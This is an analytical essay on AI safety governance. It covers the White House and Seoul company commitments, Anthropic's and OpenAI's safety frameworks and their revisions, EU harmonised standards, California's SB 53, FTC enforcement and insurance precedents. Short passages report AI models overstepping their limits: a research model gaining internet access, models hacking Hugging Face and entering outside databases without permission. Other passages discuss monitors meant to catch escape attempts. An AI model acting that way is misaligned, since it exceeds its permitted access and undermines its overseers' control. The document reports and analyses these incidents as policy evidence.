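The ISO 14001 results are encouraging for AI management standards such as EN 18286, since they suggest that better procedures can change what a company does. But the factories that Potoski and Prakash studied also had to obey the Clean Air Act, so their managers and auditors had specific legal requirements to check compliance with. AI developers have fewer such requirements.

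### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find flaws, to report what their models could and could not do, and to protect unreleased model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

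*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers separately scored each of the 16 companies using what it had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the scores and settled the rest with their colleagues.

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. Companies did well on promises that took little effort to keep or were good for business. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which also helps advertise the models. Most got full marks for labelling AI-generated pictures and sound, but half of the companies had nothing to label because none of their models produced either.

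The companies did much worse on securing model weights, where the average score was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of security measures, so a company could have had good security without disclosing it. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to satisfy two of the three security indicators, so secrecy cannot fully excuse the other companies' low scores. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had formally agreed to share non-public safety information with the government.

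Heavy polluters made up a disproportionate share of Responsible Care's members, whereas the first companies to sign the White House commitments were mostly the stronger performers. Those that signed in July averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. It is harder to tell whether the commitments changed anything, because the study had no comparison group of companies that did not sign, and some signers were probably doing much of this already. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report about six months after making a commitment, which could show what they did differently because of it.

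The July commitments were also narrow, applying only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. A company well behind the leaders could have signed without taking on any new duties until it overtook them. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed the text to cover any model more powerful than each company's own best existing model.

### The 2024 Seoul commitments

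Sixteen companies made more demanding promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four others joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company had to state which risks it would consider intolerable, how it would test for them, and how it would control them. Each company also made a promise that, unlike most of the White House commitments, could change a commercial decision: it would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below its own thresholds.

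In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks in December 2025. That left eight of the 20 signers without one ten months after the deadline. Under the four forms of bypass, those eight count as having ignored the commitment. xAI published a draft in time for the Paris summit and promised a final version within three months, but took about six.

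Publishing a safety framework is easier than following it. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a report on its safety about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about its models, but Google said it was keeping its commitments. The Seoul text set no deadline for such reports, so both sides could claim to be right. Since then, laws have required some developers to publish and follow a framework, which makes it harder to tell how many would do so by choice.

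### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It required stronger safeguards for more dangerous models, and Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards were not ready.

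Anthropic's policy affected at least one product. In May 2025 the company could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would meaningfully help someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon. It therefore released the model with its level 3 safeguards, which included filters against dangerous answers and stronger security for the model's weights. The filters cost money to run and sometimes block harmless questions, so a company that cared only about sales might have left them out.

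Eight days before that release, however, Anthropic narrowed its level 3 security standard. The earlier version had required protection against theft by the company's own employees. The new one excluded some insiders with access to the systems that handle the weights. The old requirement may have been unrealistic, since a skilled employee who works with the weights every day is very hard to stop. But Anthropic loosened the rule just before it had to comply, and changes timed this way most deserve suspicion.

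In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Thomas quotes the company as saying that it did not feel "it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" when its competitors were "blazing ahead". This reasoning is close to the adoption rule. A pause of unknown length makes d very large, and rapid progress raises v, so keeping a promise that seemed manageable in 2023 could later cause the company to lose its place among the leaders.

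Anthropic also gave reasons that went beyond its own interests. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, partly because the science of evaluation was immature. It thought a single company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers. It also argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. The new edition instead promised a public plan for improving safety and regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models. METR reviewed one of these reports in October 2026.

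According to *Time* magazine, Anthropic kept one part of its old promise, saying it would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. But a firm with a long lead loses little from a delay, so this promise applies mainly when keeping it requires little sacrifice. Because Anthropic and OpenAI are roughly level, it may rarely apply.

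The February revision is the clearest case of rewriting among these frameworks. The science had changed, and some of the old thresholds were probably outdated, but Anthropic could have replaced them with better ones and kept its promise to pause. Instead, it removed the part of the policy most likely to make it lose a lead. To its credit, it did so openly. It would have misled the public more by keeping the promise on paper and always finding its newest model just below the threshold.

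Critics tried to damage Anthropic's reputation over the change. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it, and the organisers also cited the February decision. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

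Anthropic's shares began trading the day after the statement appeared and closed 17% above their offer price, according to the Associated Press (2026). The criticism did not spoil the sale, though investors may have cared about it and still thought the shares were cheap. It could also persuade other developers that it is safer to promise less. Anthropic had the second-highest score on the White House commitments, yet it was criticized partly for withdrawing a promise that many of its rivals had never made.

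### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under the framework, OpenAI rated models on several dangers, such as hacking and help with biological weapons. OpenAI said it would not release a model that remained above "medium" risk after safeguards, and would stop developing one that remained at "critical".

A revision in April 2025 allowed OpenAI to relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's policy had contained a similar exception since 2024.

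This clause lets OpenAI change the standard later without breaking it. If every developer had such a clause, the first careless release could lower the requirements for everyone. Suppose three developers each hold new models back for a month of safety work. If one of them stops, the second may shorten its own work to two weeks. The third can then point to two competitors that are less careful. However, a conditional promise may be more believable than an absolute one that nobody expects a company to keep. Much depends on who decides whether the conditions are met, which in this case is OpenAI itself.

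A framework can also become less effective without any change to its text. Thomas says OpenAI responded to competition by cutting the time it spent on safety tests before release. If a framework requires tests but sets no minimum length for them, a company can run them in a few days and still technically comply.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 shows that developers sometimes pause work without waiting for their rivals. In August, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The second pause lasted 11 days, about a sixth of the time between its GPT-5.6 preview and GPT-6 Astra.

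The adoption rule can also explain this pause. A model that escapes its developer's control can damage the company itself, and OpenAI's models had already hacked Hugging Face that year. The benefit b was therefore unusually large, and the delay was short. OpenAI might not pause for as long over a danger that mainly threatened other people. It also paused in response to an incident, so the pause is better evidence of how the company reacts to a visible failure than of whether it would obey a threshold set in advance.

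In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI described what it changed afterwards. Its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company must also review a model before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. The first review fixes an outdated rule, since a check before public release can't prevent a model from causing harm inside the company before then.

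OpenAI also introduced safety cases. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For a model that staff will use to write code, the argument might be that the model cannot reach the internet, that monitors would catch an attempt to escape, and that tests found no gaps in either safeguard. If a new model can fool the monitors, the argument fails even though no fixed threshold has changed. A safety case therefore goes out of date more slowly than a single test score.

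A requirement to write a safety case is easy to meet on paper because the developer chooses the argument and collects the evidence. A hurried company could produce a long document that nobody with the power to stop a launch has seriously challenged. Changes that tighten the rules after an accident do not deserve the suspicion that Anthropic's security revision does. Whether such changes take hold will depend on whether a reviewer ever rejects a safety case for a model that OpenAI wants to release.

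### Changing the rules as knowledge grows

Both companies reasonably argue that a framework has to change because nobody could have written a good one in 2023. The early versions had to set thresholds for abilities that no model yet had, using tests that did not yet exist. A company that kept every early rule would waste effort on some harmless models and miss dangers it had not foreseen. King's finding that effective programmes have a way to adjust their rules supports their argument.

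The argument justifies changing rules, but not letting a developer decide alone when to loosen its own. A developer could apply stricter rules immediately and looser ones only to models it has not yet started training. This would preserve most of its flexibility but prevent it from relaxing a rule to release a model that had just failed. It could also ask an outside reviewer to publish an opinion on each proposed change before it takes effect. Neither measure would have prevented Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, but both would have made the narrower security change in May 2025 harder.

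### Private consensus standards

Mueller and Yoo think AI needs something more specific than company promises and more flexible than regulation. They favour voluntary standards that companies, academics and civil society groups write together in private standards bodies. They claim this is better than the regulation governments are likely to produce, though they do not claim it is ideal.

One argument for letting private bodies set standards is that they can use expertise that governments struggle to hire, since new AI PhDs can earn as much as $800,000 a year. Another is that both standards and the bodies that write them can compete. Many people expected Bluetooth to become the usual way to connect devices to a local network, but Wi-Fi won because it was faster and had a longer range. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, grew frustrated with the IETF's slow pace and helped set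 up a separate body for web standards. Laws are harder to replace, and the EU had to rework its draft AI Act after ChatGPT appeared.

In their 2022 paper on transformative AI (TAI), *How Technical Safety Standards Could Promote TAI Safety*, O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung pointed out that governments often build regulations on existing standards. If nobody has turned good safety practices into standards by the time governments want to regulate, the law may leave those practices out. Because standards bodies work slowly, the paper urged people concerned about AI safety to get involved early and to consider whether the field needs a new body of its own.

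The strongest objection to Mueller and Yoo is that the internet standards they admire needed little outside enforcement. A computer maker that ignored TCP/IP could not connect its customers to the internet, whereas a developer that ignores a safety standard may release its model sooner. Competition between standards also works differently. Buyers chose Wi-Fi because it served them better, but developers may prefer the less demanding of two safety standards.

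Mueller and Yoo concede that some AI standards will only add costs for the firms that adopt them, at least at first, and that AI systems depend less on worldwide uniformity than the internet does. But they argue that firms will still comply because they fear regulation, lawsuits and public anger. They cite research on corporate environmental policy by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), which supports the idea that the threat of regulation can lead firms to act voluntarily.

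Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, is a reason not to rely on public hostility and the threat of regulation to make companies keep their commitments. Chemical companies faced both, yet the program's members did not improve their environmental performance faster than other firms. A threat works only if outsiders can tell which companies deserve to be punished. King and Lenox could compare chemical companies because the law required those companies to report their emissions every year, but nobody has comparable figures for AI developers.

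The objection is weaker against the argument of O'Keefe and colleagues, because a standard that few firms follow can still be useful if a legislature later makes it binding. But their approach relies on standards, which usually spread the leading developers' existing practices to other firms. This raises the minimum level of safety but may do little about the most capable models, whose developers are often the first to encounter a new danger. A standard could also become outdated before any law refers to it.

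Thomas proposes requiring AI developers to join an industry body that writes and enforces rules under the supervision of a government agency, as American stockbrokers must join FINRA. The rules would still draw on the industry's expertise. The body would be based on the Frontier Model Forum, an association that most leading companies have already joined. It could set minimum testing periods and suspend models that broke the rules, and its members could coordinate without breaking antitrust law. Updates to its tests could take effect immediately, and the agency could reverse them later.

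This would supply the penalties that Responsible Care lacked. But FINRA has more than 3,000 members, while Thomas expects the AI body to have perhaps a dozen, each with a seat on the board. Those companies would know far more about the models than the agency supervising them, and the agency would have to be willing to overrule them.

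## Standards backed by law

A chemical company could break its Responsible Care promises and lose little more than goodwill. A law can add a penalty, but legislators first have to choose which rule it enforces. They can require firms to follow a standard that experts have written, or require each firm to write and follow its own rules. Even without a new law, authorities can use existing laws against deceiving customers to act against a firm that breaks a public promise.

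### Three ways to enforce a two-week test

In the adoption game, a safety standard gave an outside laboratory two weeks with each new model before release. Suppose a government wants to give that rule legal force.

A legislature could pass a law that requires developers to test for dangerous abilities and counts following a named standard as compliance. A standards body then writes the two-week period into the standard. A developer may use a different method but must show that it meets the law.

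The law could instead require every developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, without specifying how long outside testing must last. One developer might promise two weeks of outside testing, and another might promise "appropriate" outside testing. If both release a model after one week of testing, the first has broken the law and the second probably has not.

Finally, a consumer protection agency can act even if the government passes no AI law. If a developer tells customers that a laboratory tests every model for two weeks, but the laboratory gets only one week, the agency can treat the statement as deception. A developer that said nothing about testing faces little risk of such action.

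| | Named standard | Firm's own framework | Ban on deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the detailed rule | A standards body | The developer | The developer, in its public statements |
| How the rule changes | A new edition, which the government has to accept | The developer publishes a revision | The developer changes what it says |
| Effect on a firm that promises little | The same as on any other firm | Light | Almost none |

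### What a cited standard does for a company

Europe uses the named-standard route for high-risk AI. European Commission officials attend meetings of JTC 21, the committee that drafts the standards, but do not write the text. After a standard is published, the Commission checks it against the AI Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal, with an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements, as the Commission explains.

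Once a standard is cited, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, and authorities bear the burden of proving otherwise. EN 18286, the first cited standard, helps a company show that its quality management is adequate, but not that its hiring software is accurate. A certificate for the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption, because the Commission found that the standard's goals and definitions differ from the Act's.

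For some systems the presumption also saves money. A company that sells biometric identification can check its own conformity if it follows cited standards, but has to use an outside assessor if it doesn't. The saving is a reward for conforming, written as s in the adoption rule. For hiring software and most other high-risk uses, the provider checks its own conformity either way, so the reward is mainly legal certainty.

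Each citation refers to a particular edition. If a committee improves a test, the new edition has no legal effect until the Commission has reviewed and cited it. This protects the public against a committee that quietly weakens its standard, but it adds another delay to an already slow process.

### Europe chooses GSM

Governments that name a standard must also decide when to name it. Mobile telephony is an unusually good case for comparison because Europe and the United States made opposite choices at about the same time.

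In the 1980s most European countries had their own analogue mobile systems, so a phone from one country often did not work in another. Europe's postal and telephone administrations set up a working party in 1982 to design a common digital system, which became GSM. In September 1987 operators from 13 countries agreed to introduce it, and the European Community told its members to reserve radio frequencies for it (Gandal, Salant and Waverman, 2003, *Standards in wireless telephone networks*).

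The FCC, the US communications regulator, approved a single analogue standard in the early 1980s. For digital service, it let each operator choose, and operators used four standards, including GSM and CDMA, a newer technology that the American company Qualcomm promoted.

Europe got digital phones sooner than the United States. It had more than a million GSM users by the end of 1993, and every country had at least one GSM operator by March 1995, when the FCC finished its first auction of the new frequencies. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing a standard, because American operators were late partly for lack of licences, which the FCC could have issued earlier without choosing one.

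Gruber and Verboven (2001), in *The evolution of markets under entry and standards regulation*, tried to separate these effects using data on 140 countries from 1981 to 1997. Mobile phones spread more slowly in countries with competing analogue systems, by about 6–7% a year in the more detailed estimates. Competing digital systems also appeared to slow the spread, but that estimate was too imprecise to rely on because only eight countries had them. Late licensing also did harm, which Gruber and Verboven expected to last until about 2002.

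*Entry, standards and competition* (Koski and Kretschmer, 2005) also found that a single standard brought digital service sooner and helped it spread. But operators that shared a standard competed less aggressively on price than operators that used rival standards.

Europe's early advantage in coverage did not last, and the American public eventually got most of what it wanted from a common standard without having one. GSM customers could use their phones abroad from the start, while Americans had trouble outside their own operator's area. But by 2003 CDMA, GSM and a third standard, TDMA, each had nearly nationwide coverage in the United States, although no regulator had required it. Customers could also call anyone on a rival network, because the networks connected to each other.

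### The next generation of phones

The American approach looked better when the industry moved to third-generation (3G) service. CDMA had survived in the American market, and both of the main 3G designs used its methods. If every country had required GSM, Qualcomm would have had far fewer places to prove that CDMA worked. Cabral and Salant, in *Evolving Technologies and Standard*, give a theoretical reason to expect this. When firms share a standard, each has less reason to pay for its own research because it can benefit from the others'.

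European officials tried to repeat their success. According to *Wireless Infrastructure* (2015), Europe and Japan hoped for one 3G design on one worldwide frequency band, with upgrades at a predictable pace, but the plan failed. Europe's telecommunications standards body approved its design, WCDMA, in 1999, well before the technology was available. The body weighted votes by members' sales in Europe, which left Qualcomm with little say. The European Community then required service by the end of 2002, and Gandal and colleagues report that no operator in its member countries met the deadline with WCDMA.

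By January 2003 the rival design, CDMA2000, had almost 32 million subscribers worldwide, compared with 160,000 for WCDMA. Gandal and colleagues warned that Europe's choice of WCDMA could prove very costly. But WCDMA later became the more widely used of the two, and in 2008 Qualcomm gave up its planned successor to CDMA2000 in favour of LTE, which came from the GSM side of the industry. Early subscriber numbers were a poor guide to which design would win, and a government that had switched to CDMA2000 in 2003 would have regretted it.

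The 1987 and 1999 decisions differed more in what the rest of the industry could do in the meantime than in how early they came. GSM competed mostly with ageing analogue systems, while WCDMA had to compete with a design that existing CDMA operators could install as a fairly simple upgrade. GSM phones and networks also ran on the same basic standard for decades, which gave the mandate plenty of time to produce benefits.

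### When waiting helps a government

In *Standards battles and public policy*, Cabral and Kretschmer ask what a government should do if it doesn't know which of two standards is better. In their model, users arrive one at a time. Each prefers one of the standards but also values a standard more when more people already use it. Once one standard gets far enough ahead, every new user chooses it, including those who would otherwise have chosen the other.

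The government knows that most users prefer the better standard, but it doesn't know which standard that is. It can steer some users towards either one through subsidies, regulation or its own purchases, as the US government did with C2 computers. It should help the leading standard immediately if it cares only about today's users, because each new user who joins that standard benefits the largest existing group. If it cares only about future users, it should wait as long as it can and then help the standard that is behind.

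For example, suppose 60% of users prefer the better standard and a lead of four users settles the contest. If the government can intervene only once, its best move is to cancel half the lead.

| Government's action | Chance that the better standard wins |
|---|---|
| Does nothing | 84% |
| Acts when one standard leads by two, and steers one user to the other | 85% |
| Acts when one standard leads by four, and steers two users to the other | 89% |

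A standard's lead is some evidence that it is better, so the government should not erase the lead completely. But if the leader is better, helping the standard that is behind does little harm, because the leader will probably win anyway. If the leader got ahead by luck, that help delays its win and gives users time to correct the mistake. Cabral and Kretschmer suggest that governments between the two extremes may do best not to intervene.

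In this model, a patient government loses nothing by waiting, but real delays can be expensive. Gruber and Verboven cite an estimate by the economist Jerry Hausman that late licences for analogue mobile service cost the American economy $100 billion. With a safety standard, people may also get hurt while the government waits.

Waiting for a better safety standard may not produce the information that the model predicts. Phone users reveal something about quality when they choose a network, but a developer may choose one safety test over another simply because it is cheaper. A government learns which test is better only if somebody collects evidence, for example on whether AI models that passed each test later caused harm.

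Cabral and Kretschmer add that patience should depend on how long the technology will last. Patience made sense for colour television, which was likely to stay for decades, but not for digital audio tape. By that logic, a government has little reason to wait for the ideal test of an AI model's hacking ability if any test will be out of date in two years. It could adopt the best one available and replace it later. Waiting makes more sense for choices that are hard to reverse, such as which agency regulates AI.

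### The Digital Omnibus

The EU set deadlines for the AI Act before the supporting standards were ready. The Act's main duties on high-risk AI were due to start on 2 August 2026, but by then CEN and CENELEC had published only EN 18286, which the Commission had not yet cited. Providers would have had to work out for themselves what was enough to meet the law's broad requirements.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the duties until after it had confirmed that standards or other help were available, with a final deadline in case that took too long (*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2025). The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, preferred fixed dates, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Omnibus Talks Lock in Fixed Deadlines*.

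The Council of the European Union gave the Digital Omnibus on AI its final approval on 29 June 2026, and the law took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline (Garrigues, *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*). The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for changing the deadline.

| Duties | Old date | New date |
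|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | No change |

Fixed dates give companies less reason to stall than the Commission's idea of starting duties only when the standards are ready. Under that idea, a company that dislikes the duties gains from every month of argument in the committee. With a fixed date, a company that stalls may face the duties without a standard to help it. But the EU has already moved the date once because the standards weren't ready, so companies may expect it to do so again.

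The new schedule is tight. EN 18286 took about a year to go from an agreed draft to citation. If the risk management standard also takes a year from its public draft of May 2026, companies will have roughly half a year to apply it before December 2027.

The Omnibus also clarifies an exemption for products already on sale. If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to launch early. In a slow industry, the exemption could last many years. AI companies usually have to improve their products to keep their customers, so rapid progress should bring most of these products under the law sooner.

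### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the Omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose AI models. No harmonised standards exist for these duties, so a voluntary Code of Practice serves in their place. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025.

The Code has three chapters. The first two, on transparency and copyright, apply to developers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, is for developers of the most capable models, which the Act says pose "systemic risk". These developers promise to write a safety framework, define levels of risk they will not accept, and assess each model before release. They also promise to use independent outside evaluators in many cases, report serious incidents, and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each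 model.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed all three chapters of the Code when the Commission published its first list in August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, after objecting to the copyright rules. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. None of the leading Chinese developers was on the list.

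A developer that refuses to sign the Code must still obey the Act, and the Commission has said it may ask such developers for more information. Signatories can point to the Code as evidence of compliance but get no presumption of conformity. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to give a code general legal force, on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect.

The Code could still influence decisions. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer still sets its own limits on risk, as in a voluntary framework, but an official now receives the framework and can ask why the limits are so high.

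### California's SB 53 after a year

California made developers' own frameworks binding with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) see the law as a way to generate evidence through transparency. The law follows the "trust but verify" approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Developers, who know most about their models, choose how to manage the risks, and the government checks what they say.

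The law covers developers above a compute threshold, and its heaviest duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. These companies must publish a framework, review it every year and follow it. The framework must explain how the company takes account of national and international standards, so documents from NIST and ISO have some influence even though the law doesn't require anyone to follow them.

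Under California's AI safety law, a developer must publish a report before releasing a frontier model, describing what the model can do and how the company intends people to use it. Large developers must also include the results of their risk assessments. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in immediate danger (Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*). The law protects employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

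The main objection is that the state has no regular way to find out whether a company is following its framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Newsom said the law "does a little, not enough".

In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing the law (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). It observes that hypothetical dangers became documented within a year, as models exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. The guide still supports California's approach. Acting too early may entrench bad rules, but waiting may leave people unprotected. Reports from developers should make this choice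 easier because they provide evidence that governments need while they wait and that adoption figures for a safety test would not supply.

But the "verify" half of the "trust but verify" approach is still weaker than the "trust" half. According to the Carnegie report, California still has to decide which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how to sort incident reports by urgency. The report recommends stronger outside evaluation and giving the government enough information on serious incidents. It also recommends that the state prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

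Similar frameworks have followed in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. A permanent office should help with verification, since its staff can learn what a credible framework looks like by comparing several.

### Broken promises and the Federal Trade Commission

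The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a broken safety promise without any AI law, because its founding statute bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the agency's long-standing policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and concerns something that matters to their choices. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

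In 2020, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against the video service Zoom. Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption, which should prevent even the service provider from reading a conversation, but it kept keys that could have unlocked its customers' meetings. In a settlement, Zoom paid no fine but agreed to run a security programme and accept regular outside assessments. The FTC usually starts with an order like this and imposes large penalties if the company violates it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating an order from 2012.

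In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. A subpoena does not mean that a company has been found to have done anything wrong. The FTC reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received such demands. Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and could force it to change how it designs its models (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

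The easiest case to bring would be over a specific false statement of fact, such as a claim that outsiders had tested a model when they had not. A case over a promise about future conduct would be harder. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic openly withdrew its promise to pause, so customers who signed up afterwards could hardly say that it misled them. Another limit is that the ban on deception protects customers, and the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the model.

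The FTC can also act against unfair practices, even when a company has made no promise. It would have to show that a practice causes substantial harm, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the harm, and that the benefits do not outweigh it. This power might cover releasing a model with obviously weak safeguards, but companies would have little idea in advance of what the agency expects.

### Federal proposals and pre-emption

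Congress has considered a national law that would override, or pre-empt, the state laws. Developers want pre-emption because they would otherwise have to follow different rules in different states.

In June 2026 US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would pre-empt state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). It would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Labour unions and consumer groups objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

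Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that senators were working on a stricter draft in September. It would give AI companies a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions), let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws. Neither draft had become law by early December. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Athena Smith (2026) expects the November elections to leave the mix of state laws in place for now, but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight.

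Cabral and Kretschmer's argument somewhat supports Congress leaving the states alone for a while. New York's oversight office and California's reporting system are different experiments, and Congress could learn from both before it chooses. The experiments are not fully independent, though, because a developer will often apply the strictest state's rules everywhere.

The case for pre-emption depends on what replaces the state laws. If Congress blocks them for three years and the federal rules are weak, no state can correct the mistake during that time. At its summer 2026 pace, OpenAI would release about 16 new models in those three years. Even with audits twice a year, two or three models would come out between visits, so auditors would have to check how a company makes decisions as well as its latest model.

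### Flexible duties and self-written rules

A law that requires developers to publish and follow a framework goes out of date more slowly than one that sets a fixed number, such as the American limit on computer exports. It applies to a model from 2030 as easily as to one from 2026, and developers can add new tests without waiting for a legislature to act.

The same flexibility lets a developer loosen its own rules. Under SB 53, a large developer that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't need permission. It can therefore legally shorten an inconvenient two-week test to one week. The law also puts the most pressure on firms that promise the most, which gives developers a reason to write vague promises from the start.

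Even a developer that simply breaks its promise may gain financially. Suppose it has $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for California's heavier duties, and a 20% chance of getting caught if it skips a two-week test. Two weeks of revenue is about $19 million.

- In California, the expected fine for one violation is at most $200,000. Skipping the test pays if the delay would have cost more than about 1% of those two weeks' revenue.
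- With a fine of 3% of annual turnover, as in the EU, the expected fine is $3 million. Skipping the test pays only if the delay would have cost more than about 16%.

For a larger developer, the Californian fine matters even less, while the European fine grows with the developer's revenue. The calculation leaves out bad publicity, which may deter a developer more than a $1 million fine. But bad publicity, like a fine, depends on somebody discovering the violation, so better verification would strengthen both deterrents.

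Legislators can write a flexible duty without letting firms decide what it requires. The European Union's Digital Omnibus, for example, includes a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if people can predictably get such images from its system and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Safeguards are adequate under the text if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. Providers therefore have to keep up as the best filters improve, and they can't lower the requirement by rewriting their own policies.

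The Senate draft's duty of care could work in a similar way. A court would ask whether a developer took reasonable precautions, and a published standard would help it decide what was reasonable. The drawback is that a developer may not learn its precautions were inadequate until after an accident. With a named standard, it could find out earlier, so the two approaches complement each other. The standard can describe what is known to work today, and the broader duty still applies if a new model makes that standard obsolete.

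This combination would work less well for the most capable models. If only two or three companies have faced a danger and none has a good answer, all of them could meet a "state of the art" duty with safeguards that fail. For those models, a regulator needs the power to say that the best available precautions are not enough. The Senate draft's power to block a model would provide that, whereas SB 53 leaves the judgment to the developer.

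## Enforcement by customers, insurers and auditors

An insurer that will have to pay for an accident has a reason to look for violations that a regulator may never discover. It can refuse cover or raise premiums without waiting for a legislature. A company that every seller depends on can do much the same through its contracts. But insurers and large customers seldom do all the checking themselves, and the firm being inspected often hires the inspector.

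### Fire insurers and Underwriters Laboratories

In 1835 Zachariah Allen, a mill owner in Rhode Island, asked for a lower fire insurance premium because he had made his mill safer. The insurer refused, so Allen and other owners set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and covered only mills that passed an inspection. Such mutuals later pressed their members to install automatic sprinklers, and premiums fell to a small fraction of the old rate. Some of that fall came from turning unsafe mills away, so it overstates how many fires the inspections prevented.

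Electrical wiring was harder to inspect, because nobody can judge a cable's insulation by walking round a building. Insurers sent William Merrill, an electrical inspector, to check the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893. A year later, he used insurers' money to open the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) treats UL as a precedent for insuring AI.

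A manufacturer pays UL to test a product against a published standard. If the product passes, it can carry UL's mark, and inspectors visit the factory to check that later units match the one UL tested. No law required early manufacturers to do this. But insurers paid for fire damage, and they could charge more for a building full of untested equipment or refuse to cover it.

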